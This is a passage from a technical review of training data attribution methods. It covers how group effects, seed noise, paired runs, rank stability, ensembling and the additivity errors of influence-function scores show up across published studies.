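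Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) studied natural groups with logistic regression in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. Their training problem has a single best solution, so seeds add no noise and a weak measured effect reflects a weak true effect. In one of their datasets, made up of texts about chemicals and diseases, each labelling rule attached either only positive or only negative labels, so its examples pushed the model in one direction. Rules that labelled more examples had larger effects, at least partly because removing one shifted the balance between the two classes.

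Their other dataset consisted of sentence pairs written by crowdworkers. The number of examples a worker had written did not predict the worker's effect, and workers who improved the model on some genres of text made it worse on others. Koh and colleagues computed these effects with influence functions, but the rankings agreed fairly well with those from actual retraining, with rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.86 across genres. We can't tell from these results how far helpful and harmful examples cancelled within each worker's contribution, because differences in quality would also keep the number of examples from predicting the effect.

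Whether a group is aligned also depends on the query. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning*, trained image networks on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and adapted them to smaller tasks such as CIFAR-10. The ImageNet class "sorrel horse" helped the network recognize horses in CIFAR-10, but it also led the network to mistake a particular dog for a horse. These effects would partly cancel in a query averaged over all the test images, while narrower queries would measure them separately.

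### When a large removal changes the noise

So far $\sigma$ has been the same with and without the group. If it differs, the number of runs on each side becomes

$$R = \frac{4\,(\sigma_D^2 + \sigma_{D\setminus G}^2)}{\Delta_G^2},$$

where $\sigma_D$ and $\sigma_{D\setminus G}$ are the standard deviations between runs on the full data and on the data without the group. For small groups the correction should usually be tiny. Even if the noise variance were inversely proportional to the size of the training set, removing 100 of 50,000 photographs would raise it by only 0.2%. Removing half of them would double it, and the 8 runs for an effect of 0.1 would become 12.

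Jain and colleagues report mean accuracy on CIFAR-10 over ten runs, before and after removing whole ImageNet classes. With all the classes, accuracy was 81.16% (standard deviation 0.30 points). It rose to 83.64% (0.40) without the most harmful classes and fell to 75.53% (0.42) with only a hand-picked set of relevant classes. These changes of 2.5 and 5.6 points are much larger than the standard deviations, so a single run with each set of classes would have been enough to see either one.

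A standard deviation estimated from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter, so the rise from 0.30 to 0.40 may well be due to chance. Removing the harmful classes lowered the standard deviation on six of the 11 target tasks and raised it on the other five, so the effect had no consistent direction. Some changes were large, such as a fall from 0.79 to 0.30 on Caltech101, another image collection.

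These figures are for accuracy on a whole test set, which varies less than the log-odds of one photograph because it averages over many images. The gains also look somewhat larger because each task's figure is the best result over different numbers of removed classes. For some tasks, even removing this much data had no clear effect. On a flower dataset, for example, accuracy went from 82.92% to 82.89%.

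Removing even a very small group can change the noise for a single query. In a toy regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training point whose removal shifted the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. If removing a group doubled the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.2, detecting an effect of 0.1 would take 20 runs with the group and 20 without it, instead of 8 of each. Anyone who retrains without a group should therefore estimate the noise in both sets of runs instead of reusing the value from the full data.

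### Pairing runs by seed

In paired training, each run without the group uses the same seed as a run with it. As with a single example, this multiplies the number of runs needed by $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the query's values in the two runs. At $\rho = 0.9$, the random-sign group would need 80 pairs of runs instead of 800.

The two runs are identical, and $\rho$ is 1, until the first batch that contains a member of the group. After that batch, their weights differ slightly. With batches of 500, a single photograph first appears, on average, halfway through the first pass over the data. For a group of 100, there is a 63% chance that the first batch contains at least one member.

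Even a tiny difference between two runs can grow very fast. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) found that changing one initial weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent produced about as much variation between trained networks as the other sources of randomness. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) multiplied one weight by 1.001 and kept the seed the same. After 128 passes over the data, the two networks disagreed on 5.14% of predictions, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds. If disagreement is a fair guide to the variance of the difference, pairing runs by seed would reduce the number needed from 800 to about 792. In short trainings, the changed weight caused much less disagreement than a new seed, so pairing should be more useful there.

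*Learned, Then Lost* (2026) followed the same process in a small language model. Speck and Shepard trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters under eight seeds, and at step 200 of 9,536 they replaced one of the 256 rows of text in a batch. Models with the same seed had identical weights until then. The distance between the weights of an altered run and its unaltered twin was 1.4 after 50 steps, 8.7 after 100 and about 235 at the end. Two runs with different seeds ended about 533 apart.

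The effect of the inserted passage faded over the same period. Fifty steps after the insertion, models that had seen the passage predicted it about 0.04 nats per token better than models that had seen a different one, under all eight seeds. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect a difference.

They also tested whether pairing still reduced the noise at that point. They measured the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises along a straight line between the weights of two models. When they compared the barriers for two passages, pairing by seed gave a standard deviation of 0.0277, against 0.0286 if the values had been independent, which would reduce the number of runs needed by only about 6%. But each barrier already compares a run with its twin, so this result is weak evidence about pairing for an ordinary query such as a loss or a log-odds. The twins also remained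 far more alike than runs with different seeds, with an average barrier of 0.15 compared with 4.93, so some shared noise may have survived in other measures.

Pairing probably works better when the runs separate late. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that very small changes early in training reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge, and that this sensitivity fell rapidly as training went on. The OLMo experiment fits this pattern, because both runs started from a model already trained on 4 trillion tokens. When Banaei and colleagues replaced the same-seed comparison run with one from another seed, the variance of their measured effects rose by about 9%. If the shared seed had cancelled all of the seed noise, the variance would have risen by about 12%. This rough calculation from rounded figures suggests that pairing removed most of the seed noise.

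Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs of documents with the same-seed run, and 14 with the other run, to detect that a collection had been in the training data. Using the same seed helped only slightly because most of the variation came from differences between documents.

A few pilot pairs give a rough estimate of $\rho$. The standard error should be computed from the differences within pairs, because treating paired runs as independent would misstate the noise. Starting both runs from a late checkpoint would raise $\rho$ further, but the comparison would leave out whatever the group contributed before that checkpoint.

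## Rank stability of scores across training runs

Most people who use attribution train only one model, compute scores from it, and sort the training data by score. A different random seed would give a different order. *Rank stability* measures how similar the orders are, as the rank correlation between scores from independent training runs. In the frog example, this means training two networks on the same 50,000 photographs, scoring every photograph with each network, and computing the Spearman correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between the photographs' positions in the two lists. Identical orders give 1 and unrelated orders give about 0. With more than two runs, researchers average the correlation over all pairs.

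Rank stability reflects estimator noise and cannot reveal systematic error. A method that scored every photograph by its file size would have a rank stability of 1 and be useless for explaining the frog's log-odds. Low stability isn't a fault when the target is one particular trained network, but the target from here on is the average over seeds. (As Ilyas and Engstrom point out in *MAGIC*, averaging perfect scores for many particular networks would give perfect scores for that target too.)

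For single examples, measured stability ranges from almost none to almost perfect. K and Søgaard compared several methods on small handwriting tasks and found that leave-one-out scores and influence functions were the least stable. Changing the data order or batch size also changed the scores. By contrast, *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) ranked the training sentences of SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, under three seeds, and the rankings correlated at 0.98 to 0.99.

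That high figure is for self-influence, an example's effect on the model's loss on that same example. Self-influence depends heavily on the size of the example's gradient, and a sentence that is hard for one network to fit is probably hard for another. A score for a separate query also depends on the gradient's direction, which may well be less consistent across runs.

The definition of the score matters too. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) introduced a score that averages an example's effect over many subsets of the training data, and its rankings held up better under training noise than those of leave-one-out or the Shapley value, a related average with different weights. (The lower variation that Panda and colleagues reported for f-INE concerns the size of scores across seeds, not their order.)

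### When grouping raises the correlation

Suppose the photographs come from websites with $m$ photographs each. Photograph $i$ from website $g$ gets the following score in run $r$:

$$\hat\tau_{ir} = a_g + w_i + \gamma_{ir}.$$

Here $a_g$ is the part that all the website's photographs share, $w_i$ is the photograph's own part, and $\gamma_{ir}$ is the estimator noise. The first two parts repeat in every run, so together they equal the true effect plus any systematic error. Call the variances of the three parts $B$, $W$ and $\eta$. If the noise is independent between runs, the correlation between the scores from two runs is

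$$\frac{B+W}{B+W+\eta}.$$

Now average the scores within each website. The shared part stays as it was. If the noise is also independent between photographs, the variances of the other two parts fall by a factor of $m$, and the correlation becomes

$$\frac{B+W/m}{B+W/m+\eta/m} = \frac{mB+W}{mB+W+\eta}.$$

In the form on the right, grouping has the same effect on stability as multiplying $B$ by $m$, so it has no effect if $B$ is zero. This is the case for random groups, where averaging the scores of 100 photographs cuts both the noise variance and the variance of the real differences between groups to a hundredth.

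Photographs from one website may also share some of their noise within a run, and averaging over the website does not reduce this shared part. The table shows the effect for $m = 100$ and $\eta = 1$, where single scores always have a stability of 0.50.

| Groups of 100 | $B$ | $W$ | Share of noise common to a group | Stability of group scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites, independent noise | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.92 |
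| Websites | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1% | 0.85 |
| Websites | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.50 |
| Websites | 0.1 | 0.9 | 20% | 0.34 |
| Random groups | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

These are Pearson correlations. Rank correlations would be slightly lower if the scores are normally distributed (0.48 instead of 0.50, and 0.91 instead of 0.92).

The general rule is simple. Let $\beta = B/(B+W)$ be the fraction of the signal that a group shares, and $\varphi$ the fraction of the noise that it shares. Grouping multiplies the ratio of signal variance to noise variance by

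$$\frac{1+(m-1)\beta}{1+(m-1)\varphi}.$$

Group scores are more stable than scores for single examples when $\beta$ exceeds $\varphi$, and less stable when $\varphi$ exceeds $\beta$. Larger groups increase the difference in both cases. The usual argument that errors average out over many examples applies only when $\varphi$ is zero.

### Why similar examples share errors

Influence functions and TracIn both multiply a training example's gradient $g_i$ by a vector that depends on the query. In run $r$, this vector is $v + d_r$, where $v$ is its average over seeds and $d_r$ is the run's deviation from that average. If the training gradients were the same in every run, which is only approximately true, the noise in the example's score would be $g_i^{\top} d_r$, so two examples with similar gradients would have similar errors. For example, if one network relies too much on green backgrounds,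 every photograph of a frog on grass will get too high a score, and adding more such photographs to the group won't average out the error.

Exact copies are the limiting case. Hammoudeh and Lowd observe that the checkpoint version of TracIn gives two identical training examples the same score. The idealised version, which follows every training step, almost certainly gives them different scores, although their expected scores are equal. The checkpoint scores of 100 copies share all of their noise, so their average is exactly as noisy as any one score.

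This makes it hard to choose groups whose scores will be stable. Photographs that look alike probably share more of their true effect, which raises $\beta$, but they also share more of the checkpoint's error. Grouping helps to the extent that websites differ more along $v$ than along the directions in which networks trained with different seeds deviate from $v$.

The test data are another source of shared error, because every training example's score depends on them. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, scored 200 fine-tuning examples by their effect on a simple linear model of when Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refuses a request. When they fitted the linear model to different sets of evaluation prompts, the rankings correlated at 0.862 between a set of 5,326 harmful prompts and a set of 3,986, although the sets overlapped, which must have raised the correlation.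 With sets of 2,000 prompts, the rankings agreed much less.

Half of the fine-tuning examples were refusals of harmful requests and half were answers to harmless ones. The average scores of the two halves differed by 0.72 standard deviations when the evaluation set mixed harmful and harmless prompts, but by only 0.08 to 0.25 when all the prompts were harmful. Much of this change is probably a real effect of the prompts and not noise, but scoring a larger group of training examples would not have corrected for an unrepresentative set of prompts.

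Two training runs are enough for a rough estimate of all these quantities. Subtract each run's mean score, then average the products of pairs of scores:

- The same photograph in different runs gives $B + W$.
- Two photographs from one website in different runs give $B$.
- Two photographs from one website in the same run give $B$ plus the shared noise.

The variance of the scores within a run is $B + W + \eta$, so measuring it lets us solve for the last unknown. The estimate of $B$ will be poor if there are only a few websites, but it requires no further training.

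### Tasks and mechanisms in a tabular model

In *From Behavior to Provenance*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) directly compared the stability of scores for single examples and scores for groups. They studied a tabular foundation model, a network that takes a table with some labelled rows and predicts the labels of the other rows without further training. Such models learn mostly from artificial tables, and this one was trained on a fixed collection of 5,000 synthetic tasks. Each task was a table with a record of how it was generated. The record listed the type of causal structure and whether the generator had added missing values, confounding, shifts, or "shortcut" columns that predict the label in the labelled rows but become unreliable in the rest.

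The researchers trained a small model, NanoTabPFN, on these tasks and tested it on 22 real datasets. Their main query was the mean ROC-AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive row above a random negative one. They scored every task with influence functions, TracIn, TRAK and a baseline that measures the similarity of internal representations. They then averaged the scores within each group of tasks that shared a generating mechanism.

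Averaging the scores in each group, rather than summing them, was a sensible choice. If the mean score is not zero, a group's sum depends partly on its size. Group sizes are the same in every run, so a ranking by sums would look stable even if the scores were pure noise around that mean.

| Method | Stability by task | Stability by mechanism | Fall in ROC-AUC without the top 10% of tasks | Excess over random removal |
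|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| TracIn | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| TRAK | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Representation similarity | 0.70 | 0.72 | −0.002 | −0.005 |

Grouping raised the stability of all four methods, by between 0.02 and 0.06. Bouadi and colleagues call the improvement modest, and the scores for single tasks were already fairly stable. Their introduction gives a rise from 0.82 to 0.86, which doesn't match any single method, the average of all four (0.78 to 0.83), or the average of the three gradient-based methods (0.81 to 0.86). The discrepancy doesn't affect the direction of the result.

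These gains are much smaller than we would expect if the noise were independent. The paper gives no group sizes, so this example assumes 500 tasks per mechanism. A stability of 0.85 means that the signal has 5.7 times the variance of the noise. If mechanisms accounted for 1% of the signal and the noise were independent, grouping would multiply that ratio by six and raise the stability to 0.97. The measured stability of 0.91 means that grouping multiplied the ratio by 1.8.

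Either the mechanisms account for less than 0.2% of the signal, or tasks with the same mechanism share noise. Shared noise seems more likely, because the scores carried some information about mechanisms. When the query was a particular kind of failure, the scores separated tasks with the relevant mechanism from the others with a ROC-AUC of about 0.60, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This inference is rough because one task can have several mechanisms, so the groups overlap.

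A control with shuffled labels would help settle the question, but the paper doesn't report one. Without any retraining, one could randomly reassign the mechanism records to tasks, recompute the group averages, and repeat this many times. The variance formula predicts that these shuffled groups would have a stability near 0.85, the task-level value. If real mechanisms reached 0.91 and shuffled groups rarely did, the gain would have to come from something that the members of a mechanism share.

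It is also unclear how far these figures apply to new training runs. Bouadi and colleagues measured stability across "seed and checkpoint variants" but did not say how many variants they used. Two checkpoints from one run share their starting weights and most of their training, so their scores should agree better than scores from two seeds.

The removal tests instead measured whether highly scored tasks mattered. When the researchers retrained without the 5% of tasks that influence functions ranked highest, ROC-AUC fell by 0.013. Removing a random 5% lowered it by 0.002, with a standard deviation of 0.004 over four random sets, and removing the lowest-ranked 5% raised it by 0.003. Removing the highest-ranked tasks therefore lowered ROC-AUC by 0.011 more than random removal did. This difference is nearly three standard deviations, which is encouraging, but the standard deviation comes from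 only four random sets. If the spread at 10% was similar, the figures in the table for TracIn and TRAK are too small to distinguish from zero.

For a query that tested the model on shortcuts, the researchers removed only tasks with shortcut columns. According to the abstract, removing the tasks that influence functions ranked highest lowered performance by 0.043, compared with 0.016 for random ones, a difference of 0.027. The results section gives the difference as 0.030, and rounding can't explain the discrepancy. TracIn's difference was smaller, at 0.023, although shortcut tasks were more common in its top 5% (1.81 times their share of the whole collection, compared with 1.60 times for influence functions).

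Representation similarity had a stability of 0.70, yet removing its top-ranked tasks did less damage than removing random ones. Its rankings were repeatable but, as far as these tests can show, uninformative. The tests covered only rankings of single tasks. None of the reported removals took out every task with a given mechanism, so the mechanism scores, which are more stable, have not been tested in this way.

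### Rank correlations over a few groups

The stability of 0.85 is a more precise estimate than the 0.91, because it is calculated over 5,000 tasks and the 0.91 over only a small number of mechanisms. *Shaping the Prior* (Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) doesn't state the number of mechanisms. It describes a generator with five basic families of causal structure, hybrids of them, and a range of options for missing values, confounding, shortcuts and shifts, which suggests between ten and a few dozen mechanisms.

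With few groups, each change of position has a large effect on the rank correlation. If two runs' rankings of five websites differ only by a swap of two neighbours, the Spearman correlation is 0.9 instead of 1. Two unrelated rankings of five websites have a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

For a single pair of runs, a correlation of 0.91 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 0.98 over ten groups and 0.75 to 0.97 over 20, using the usual approximation. A correlation of 0.85 over 5,000 tasks has an interval of 0.84 to 0.86. With so few mechanisms, one pair of runs could not have distinguished 0.91 from 0.85. More runs would narrow the interval, but by less than the number of pairs suggests, because the pairs share runs. Five runs make ten pairs, and each run appears in four of them. All four methods improved, which is some reassurance, but they were presumably scoring the same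 models and certainly the same mechanisms.

Few groups also bias the result. Vary and colleagues derive the bias of a Spearman correlation computed over $k$ independent units as

$$\frac{3(\kappa-\rho)}{k+1},$$

where $\rho$ is the true Spearman correlation and $\kappa$ is Kendall's correlation, which compares how many pairs of units the two rankings put in the same order and in opposite orders. For scores that follow bell curves, $\rho = 0.91$ goes with a $\kappa$ of about 0.74. Ten groups would then give a value about 0.05 too low on average, while with 5,000 tasks the bias is negligible. Comparisons of group and single scores are therefore slightly unfair to the groups, and averaging over more pairs of runs doesn't remove the bias. Vary and colleagues give a correction that does, using the Kendall correlation from the same data.

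### Three seeds of reinforcement learning

Measuring rank stability requires the same training examples in both runs. In online reinforcement learning, a language model writes responses, a reward function grades them, and training makes the highly graded ones more likely. Each run therefore produces its own training data. A response from one run usually has no counterpart in another, so only results about kinds or groups of responses can be compared across runs.

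In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) made such a comparison with BehaviorTrace, a set of tests for attribution methods in this setting. He trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another nonsense word, "QZXBT". After a short supervised warm-up, he gave a bonus reward during the first 200 of 1,000 training steps to some of the responses that contained QZXBT. An attribution method should give high scores to the responses that received the bonus.

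In one test, the 16 responses in each training step shared a single gradient, so each step was in effect a group. The results varied little between seeds. With cosine similarity between gradients, 38% to 42% of the top-ranked responses under each seed had received the bonus, compared with about 9% by chance.

But ranking the steps by gradient size alone, without reference to QZXBT, gave 39% to 42%. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares the rewards of responses to the same prompt and makes no update when all the rewards are equal. The bonus created differences in reward, so the steps that contained it tended to have larger gradients. Among the early steps that updated the model, every method was within 3 percentage points of chance. The group scores were stable because they separated the steps that updated the model from those that did not.

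Nautiyal then scored single responses. He generated new responses from a checkpoint at step 100 and measured how often a method ranked a response containing QZXBT above one without it from the same prompt. At that step, 82% to 93% of responses contained the word, so a response without it was unusual, and ranking responses by their probability under the model did at least as well as any gradient method. The figures below are corrected for that probability, and guessing would score 0.5.

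| Seed | Gradient direction | Gradient size only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.486 | 0.726 |
| 1 | 0.624 | 0.524 |
| 2 | 0.629 | 0.737 |

Someone who ran only seed 1 would conclude that the gradient's direction identifies the behaviour and its size does not, while someone who ran only seed 0 would conclude the opposite. Nautiyal had decided in advance that direction would have to clearly beat both chance and gradient size, and it did not do so with any seed.

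The training seed may not be the main cause. When Nautiyal generated new responses from the seed-1 checkpoint, the direction score fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is no longer distinguishable from guessing. Judging by the published interval for the first score, the two scores differ by slightly less than two standard errors, so sampling variation could explain the drop. Nautiyal acknowledges that two sets of responses per checkpoint are too few to separate this variation from differences between training runs.

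The group effect was much steadier than the scores. In an earlier, closely matched set-up, retraining without the responses that had received the bonus reduced the share of test prompts that produced QZXBT by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points under the three seeds. Removing the same number of other responses made no difference. So the responses with the bonus had an effect, but the methods failed to find them.

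One result in the study supports using a finer unit. The gradient of the QZXBT token itself pointed in the expected direction under all three seeds, with cosine similarities of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30. A whole response is a group of tokens, most of them unrelated to the planted word, so summing over the group obscured the signal from the few related ones. This test relied on knowing which token to look at, which an investigator of a natural behaviour might not know.

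### Averaging over several models

Averaging the scores from $E$ independently trained models, which researchers call ensembling, reduces estimator noise more directly. The stability of single scores, measured between two separate ensembles, is then

$$\frac{B+W}{B+W+\eta/E}.$$

With $B + W = 1$ and $\eta = 1$, ensembling ten models raises stability from 0.50 to 0.91. Grouping 100 photographs achieved about the same gain in the favourable case, but ensembling doesn't depend on how the photographs are grouped, and every photograph keeps its own score. Ensembling also reduces the noise that members of a group share, because that noise differs between runs. When a tenth of the noise is shared, groups of 100 have a stability of 0.50 with one model and 0.91 with ten. With no shared noise, combining ten models with groups of 100 gives 0.99. Systematic error stays the same in every case.

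The disadvantage is the cost of training. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution*, looked for cheaper ensembles. They tested image classifiers and a model that generates piano music, each with 5,000 training examples, and checked the scores against retrained models with the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They did not report rank stability, but less noise should raise both. (Vary and colleagues can forecast the LDS of a large ensemble from a few of its members.)

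Their first method uses dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's units. Applying different selections to one trained network gives many variants without more training. On the image tasks, TRAK scores from five trained networks and their variants had a higher LDS than scores from 25 independently trained networks. On the music task, one network and its variants did better than ten independently trained networks.

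Their other method adds several LoRA adapters, small sets of extra parameters, to a trained network and fine-tunes each on a random half of the data. One music model with three adapters matched five independent models and took 78% less time to train.

These savings are larger than noise reduction alone would explain. Variants of one network share the errors that come from its seed, so averaging over more dropout selections can't remove them. TRAK weights each training example by one minus the probability that the network gives to the correct label. In a further experiment, Deng and colleagues used the dropout variants only to compute this weight, kept the original networks for the gradients, and got a similar LDS. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from better weights rather than less noisy gradients. If so, dropout would improve stability less in methods that don't use such a weight,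 although it also helped influence functions on MNIST.

For a small classifier, training ten networks takes little compute, so averaging scores across them is the better first step. A team with a single pretrained language model usually can't train nine more. It can still group the scores or fine-tune several adapters, but every score will include errors from that one pretraining run, and comparing the adapters won't reveal those errors.

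## Systematic error when scores are summed

Averaging over more models reduces random error in the scores, but a summed score can be far off even when every score in it is exact. Suppose the training set contains the same frog photograph twice. Removing either copy alone lowers the test frog's log-odds by only 0.01, because the network can still learn from the other copy. Removing both lowers the log-odds by 0.5. The two individual effects add up to 0.02, which misses 96% of the group's effect.

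The error of a summed score therefore has three parts:

$$\sum_{i\in G}\hat\tau_i - \Delta_G = \sum_{i\in G} b_i + \Big(\sum_{i\in G}\delta_i - \Delta_G\Big) + \sum_{i\in G}\gamma_i.$$

The error in a group's summed score combines the systematic errors in its members' scores, the error from assuming that the members' effects add up, and estimator noise. Averaging over models reduces only the estimator noise.

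If every score is too low by $b$, the sum of $m$ scores is too low by $mb$, whereas independent random errors with standard deviation $s$ add up to only about $s\sqrt{m}$. If $b$ is a tenth of $s$, the systematic error is hardly noticeable in a single score, but it is as large as the random error in a group of 100 and ten times as large in a group of 10,000. Using the mean instead of the sum doesn't help, because the mean is still too low by $b$.

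Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured the effect of near-copies in a language model's fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned GPT-Neo 1.3B 1,000 times, each time on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. Of the 1,500, 1,000 were unique, and the other 500 consisted of 100 original records and four near-copies of each, made by replacing one token of the answer. Leaving out a unique record raised the model's loss on it by 1.410 on average. For records with near-copies, the average rise was 0.495, although the models reproduced the answers in these records much more closely.

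The five versions were only partly redundant. If any one version had been enough, leaving one out would have mattered only when the other four were also missing, which happens in one in 16 random halves. The average effect would have been about 0.09. Ordinary datasets contain near-copies too. In CIFAR-10, Meeus and colleagues found a photograph with an influence of 0.6680 on its own prediction and a near-copy with an influence of 0.6681.

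Copies are not always redundant. In the OLMo experiment, the effect of inserting a document grew in proportion to the number of copies, up to 32, presumably because the model was still far from memorizing the text.

### Summed scores compared with retraining in linear models

Koh and colleagues tested influence functions for groups of training examples on logistic regression, where retraining once without a group gives its true effect. Besides the groups described earlier, which came from labelling rules and crowdworkers, they constructed groups in five datasets.

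| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Predict hospital readmission | 20,000 | 127 |
| Enron | Detect spam | 4,137 | 3,289 |
| Dogfish | Tell dogs from fish | 1,800 | 2,048 |
| MNIST | Recognise digits | 55,000 | 784 |
| CDR | Link chemicals to diseases | 24,177 | 328 |

They formed groups in seven ways:

- examples with similar values of one feature
- clusters of similar inputs
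- clusters of similar gradients
- random examples from one class
- random examples from the whole dataset
- examples with a large positive influence on the loss of a chosen test example
- examples with a large negative influence on that loss

Each group held between 0.25% and 25% of the training data, and most datasets had 1,700 groups. For each group, the researchers compared the predicted effect of removing it with the actual effect of retraining without it. They measured the effect on three quantities: the prediction for a test example, the loss on that example, and the total loss on the removed examples. For the first two, the predicted effect was the sum of the members' scores.

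The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99 in every comparison. For the labelling rules it was 1. But the predicted sizes were often far from the actual ones. Predictions usually had the right sign but were too small.

The exception was groups whose removal lowered the loss on a test example. A loss can rise without limit but cannot fall below zero, so it curves in a way that tends to make a straight-line prediction understate increases and overstate decreases.

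These correlations may be higher than a user would get when comparing sources of similar size. Larger groups tend to have larger effects, and the largest groups were 100 times the size of the smallest. Koh and colleagues varied the average influence of small groups to limit this problem, but they also chose 1,200 of the 1,700 groups for their influence on particular test examples, which spreads the predicted effects widely and makes a high correlation easier to reach. The correlations were lower, at 0.77 to 0.86, for the crowdworker groups, which arose naturally.

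### Why the ranking can survive large errors

Most of the error comes from the Hessian, which measures the curvature of the loss and limits how far the parameters are predicted to move when a group is removed. An influence function uses the Hessian of the full training set, so it still includes the curvature that the removed group contributed. Koh and colleagues instead used the Hessian of the remaining data, which gives an estimate called a Newton step, and its predictions came close to the actual effects in most of their datasets.

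If a group supplies a share $s$ of the curvature along some direction in parameter space, removing it leaves only $1-s$ of the curvature, so the parameters move $1/(1-s)$ times as far in that direction as the summed score predicts. This multiplier is 1.11 if the group supplies 10% of the curvature, 2 if it supplies 50%, and 10 if it supplies 90%. Regularisation, a penalty that pulls the parameters towards zero, adds curvature that remains whichever examples are removed. Stronger regularisation therefore limits the multiplier, and in the experiments it also raised the correlation.

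In a convex problem, $s$ can't be negative, so the multiplier is never below 1. This is why the predictions tended to be too small. If the multiplier is similar for all groups, every prediction is too small by a similar factor, so the ranking of the groups doesn't change.

Koh and colleagues constructed two artificial datasets in which summed scores don't reliably rank groups by their effect. In one, each group consisted of copies of a single example, and the groups differed in how much other data constrained the parameters in the same direction. The ratio of the Newton-step effect to the predicted effect varied so much between groups that a group with a small predicted effect could have a large Newton-step effect.

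The other dataset had 120 training examples with 60 features. Removing certain pairs moved the parameters in several directions, by a different multiple of the predicted amount in each, so the overall direction differed from the prediction. For a suitably chosen test example, the predictions barely correlated with the Newton estimates, and some had the wrong sign.

Koh and colleagues designed both examples to make the method fail, so these cases show only that failure is possible. But their theory doesn't explain the high correlations on real data, because its bounds allow much larger differences between groups than the experiments found. They leave the reason open, so a high correlation on one dataset is weak evidence that the correlation will be high on another.

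For identical copies in linear regression, there is an exact formula. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, prove that removing all $c$ copies of an example has

$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times the effect of removing one copy. Here $h$ is the example's leverage, which measures how strongly the model's prediction for an example depends on that example's own label. With two copies and $h = 0.01$, the ratio is 2.02, so adding the effects is nearly right. With $h = 0.49$, it is 51.

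### Two ways to correct the sum

The multiplier $1/(1-s)$ equals $1 + s + s^2 + \dots$, and summed influence functions keep only the 1. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, add the next term. It combines the curvature of one member with the gradient of another and sums over all pairs in the group, which captures roughly how much each member's removal loosens the parameters for the others. (Their formula also adjusts for the fraction of data removed, which matters little for small groups.)

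At $s = 0.1$, the corrected multiplier is 1.1 and the true one is 1.11. At $s = 0.9$, they are 1.9 and 10, so when a group almost alone determines some part of the model, the correction recovers little of the group's effect.

Basu and colleagues tested the correction on logistic regression, mainly for one misclassified test example, by removing groups that made up between 1.6% and 60% of the training data. When random groups contained more than 36% of MNIST, the correction almost always raised the correlation with retraining by over 40%. It did little for small random groups. For groups drawn from a single class, it raised the correlation by at least 15% at every size.

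The correction takes little extra computation, just one more Hessian-vector product. Its main disadvantage is that the group score is no longer a sum, so users can't compute it by adding up stored single scores, and finding the highest-scoring group becomes an optimisation problem over pairs of examples. The correction also did not solve the problem for neural networks. On a network with two hidden layers, both the original and the corrected scores were too small, and neither correlated significantly with the results of retraining.

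Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, keep the scores additive by correcting each one separately. For logistic regression, they divide an example's score by $1-h_i$, where $h_i$ is a version of its leverage. They tested this on image, audio and text features, in datasets where the number of features was often a large fraction of the number of examples or exceeded it. They removed 0.1% to 5% of the data, in random groups and in clusters. The rescaled sums were close to the actual effects of removal, while the ordinary sums were typically too small.

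This suggests that in such datasets much of the shortfall comes from errors in the single scores rather than from overlap between group members. But the mathematical guarantee assumes that different examples overlap little, and its error bound grows with the square of the group's size. In linear regression, if two copies of an example each have $h = 0.49$, rescaling would make each score exactly right, but their sum would still be about 25 times too small.

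### Choosing the most influential set

Researchers sometimes use scores to choose a group, such as the 100 photographs whose removal would change the frog's log-odds most. If individual effects added up, these would be the 100 photographs with the highest scores. Hu and colleagues prove that choosing the highest-scoring examples can, for two reasons, select the wrong group, even in linear regression when each example's individual effect is known exactly.

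One source of error is amplification, which happens with copies and makes their combined effect larger than the sum of their single effects. In the opening example, the two copies have effects of 0.01 each and 0.5 together. If two unrelated photographs have effects of 0.1 each and 0.2 together, ranking by single effects selects the unrelated pair, although the copies have a larger combined effect. A related problem in research on outliers is masking, where one outlier hides another. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) connects that research to the failures of summed scores.

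The other reason is cancellation. Two examples can each raise the query's value when removed alone, while removing both raises it less than removing just one of them. Adding the second example to the removal set then increases the summed score, even though the actual increase in the query's value gets smaller.

An alternative is to remove the top example, refit the model, score the remaining examples again, and repeat. Hu and colleagues show that this solves the cancellation problem for pairs if the best single example belongs to the best pair. The method can't reliably find the two copies, because neither looks important at the first step. More generally, *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) shows that a stepwise method must fail if one of its earlier choices is absent from every best set of the final size, because it never drops a choice.

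Hu and colleagues found sets with a larger average effect by refitting after each choice than by ranking once, at every set size they tried. This held for linear regression, logistic regression and a small neural network on MNIST. For the neural network, they averaged over five models, so the full procedure would need five retrainings per removed example. They used approximations to avoid some of this retraining. They also criticise the linear datamodeling score for assuming additivity.

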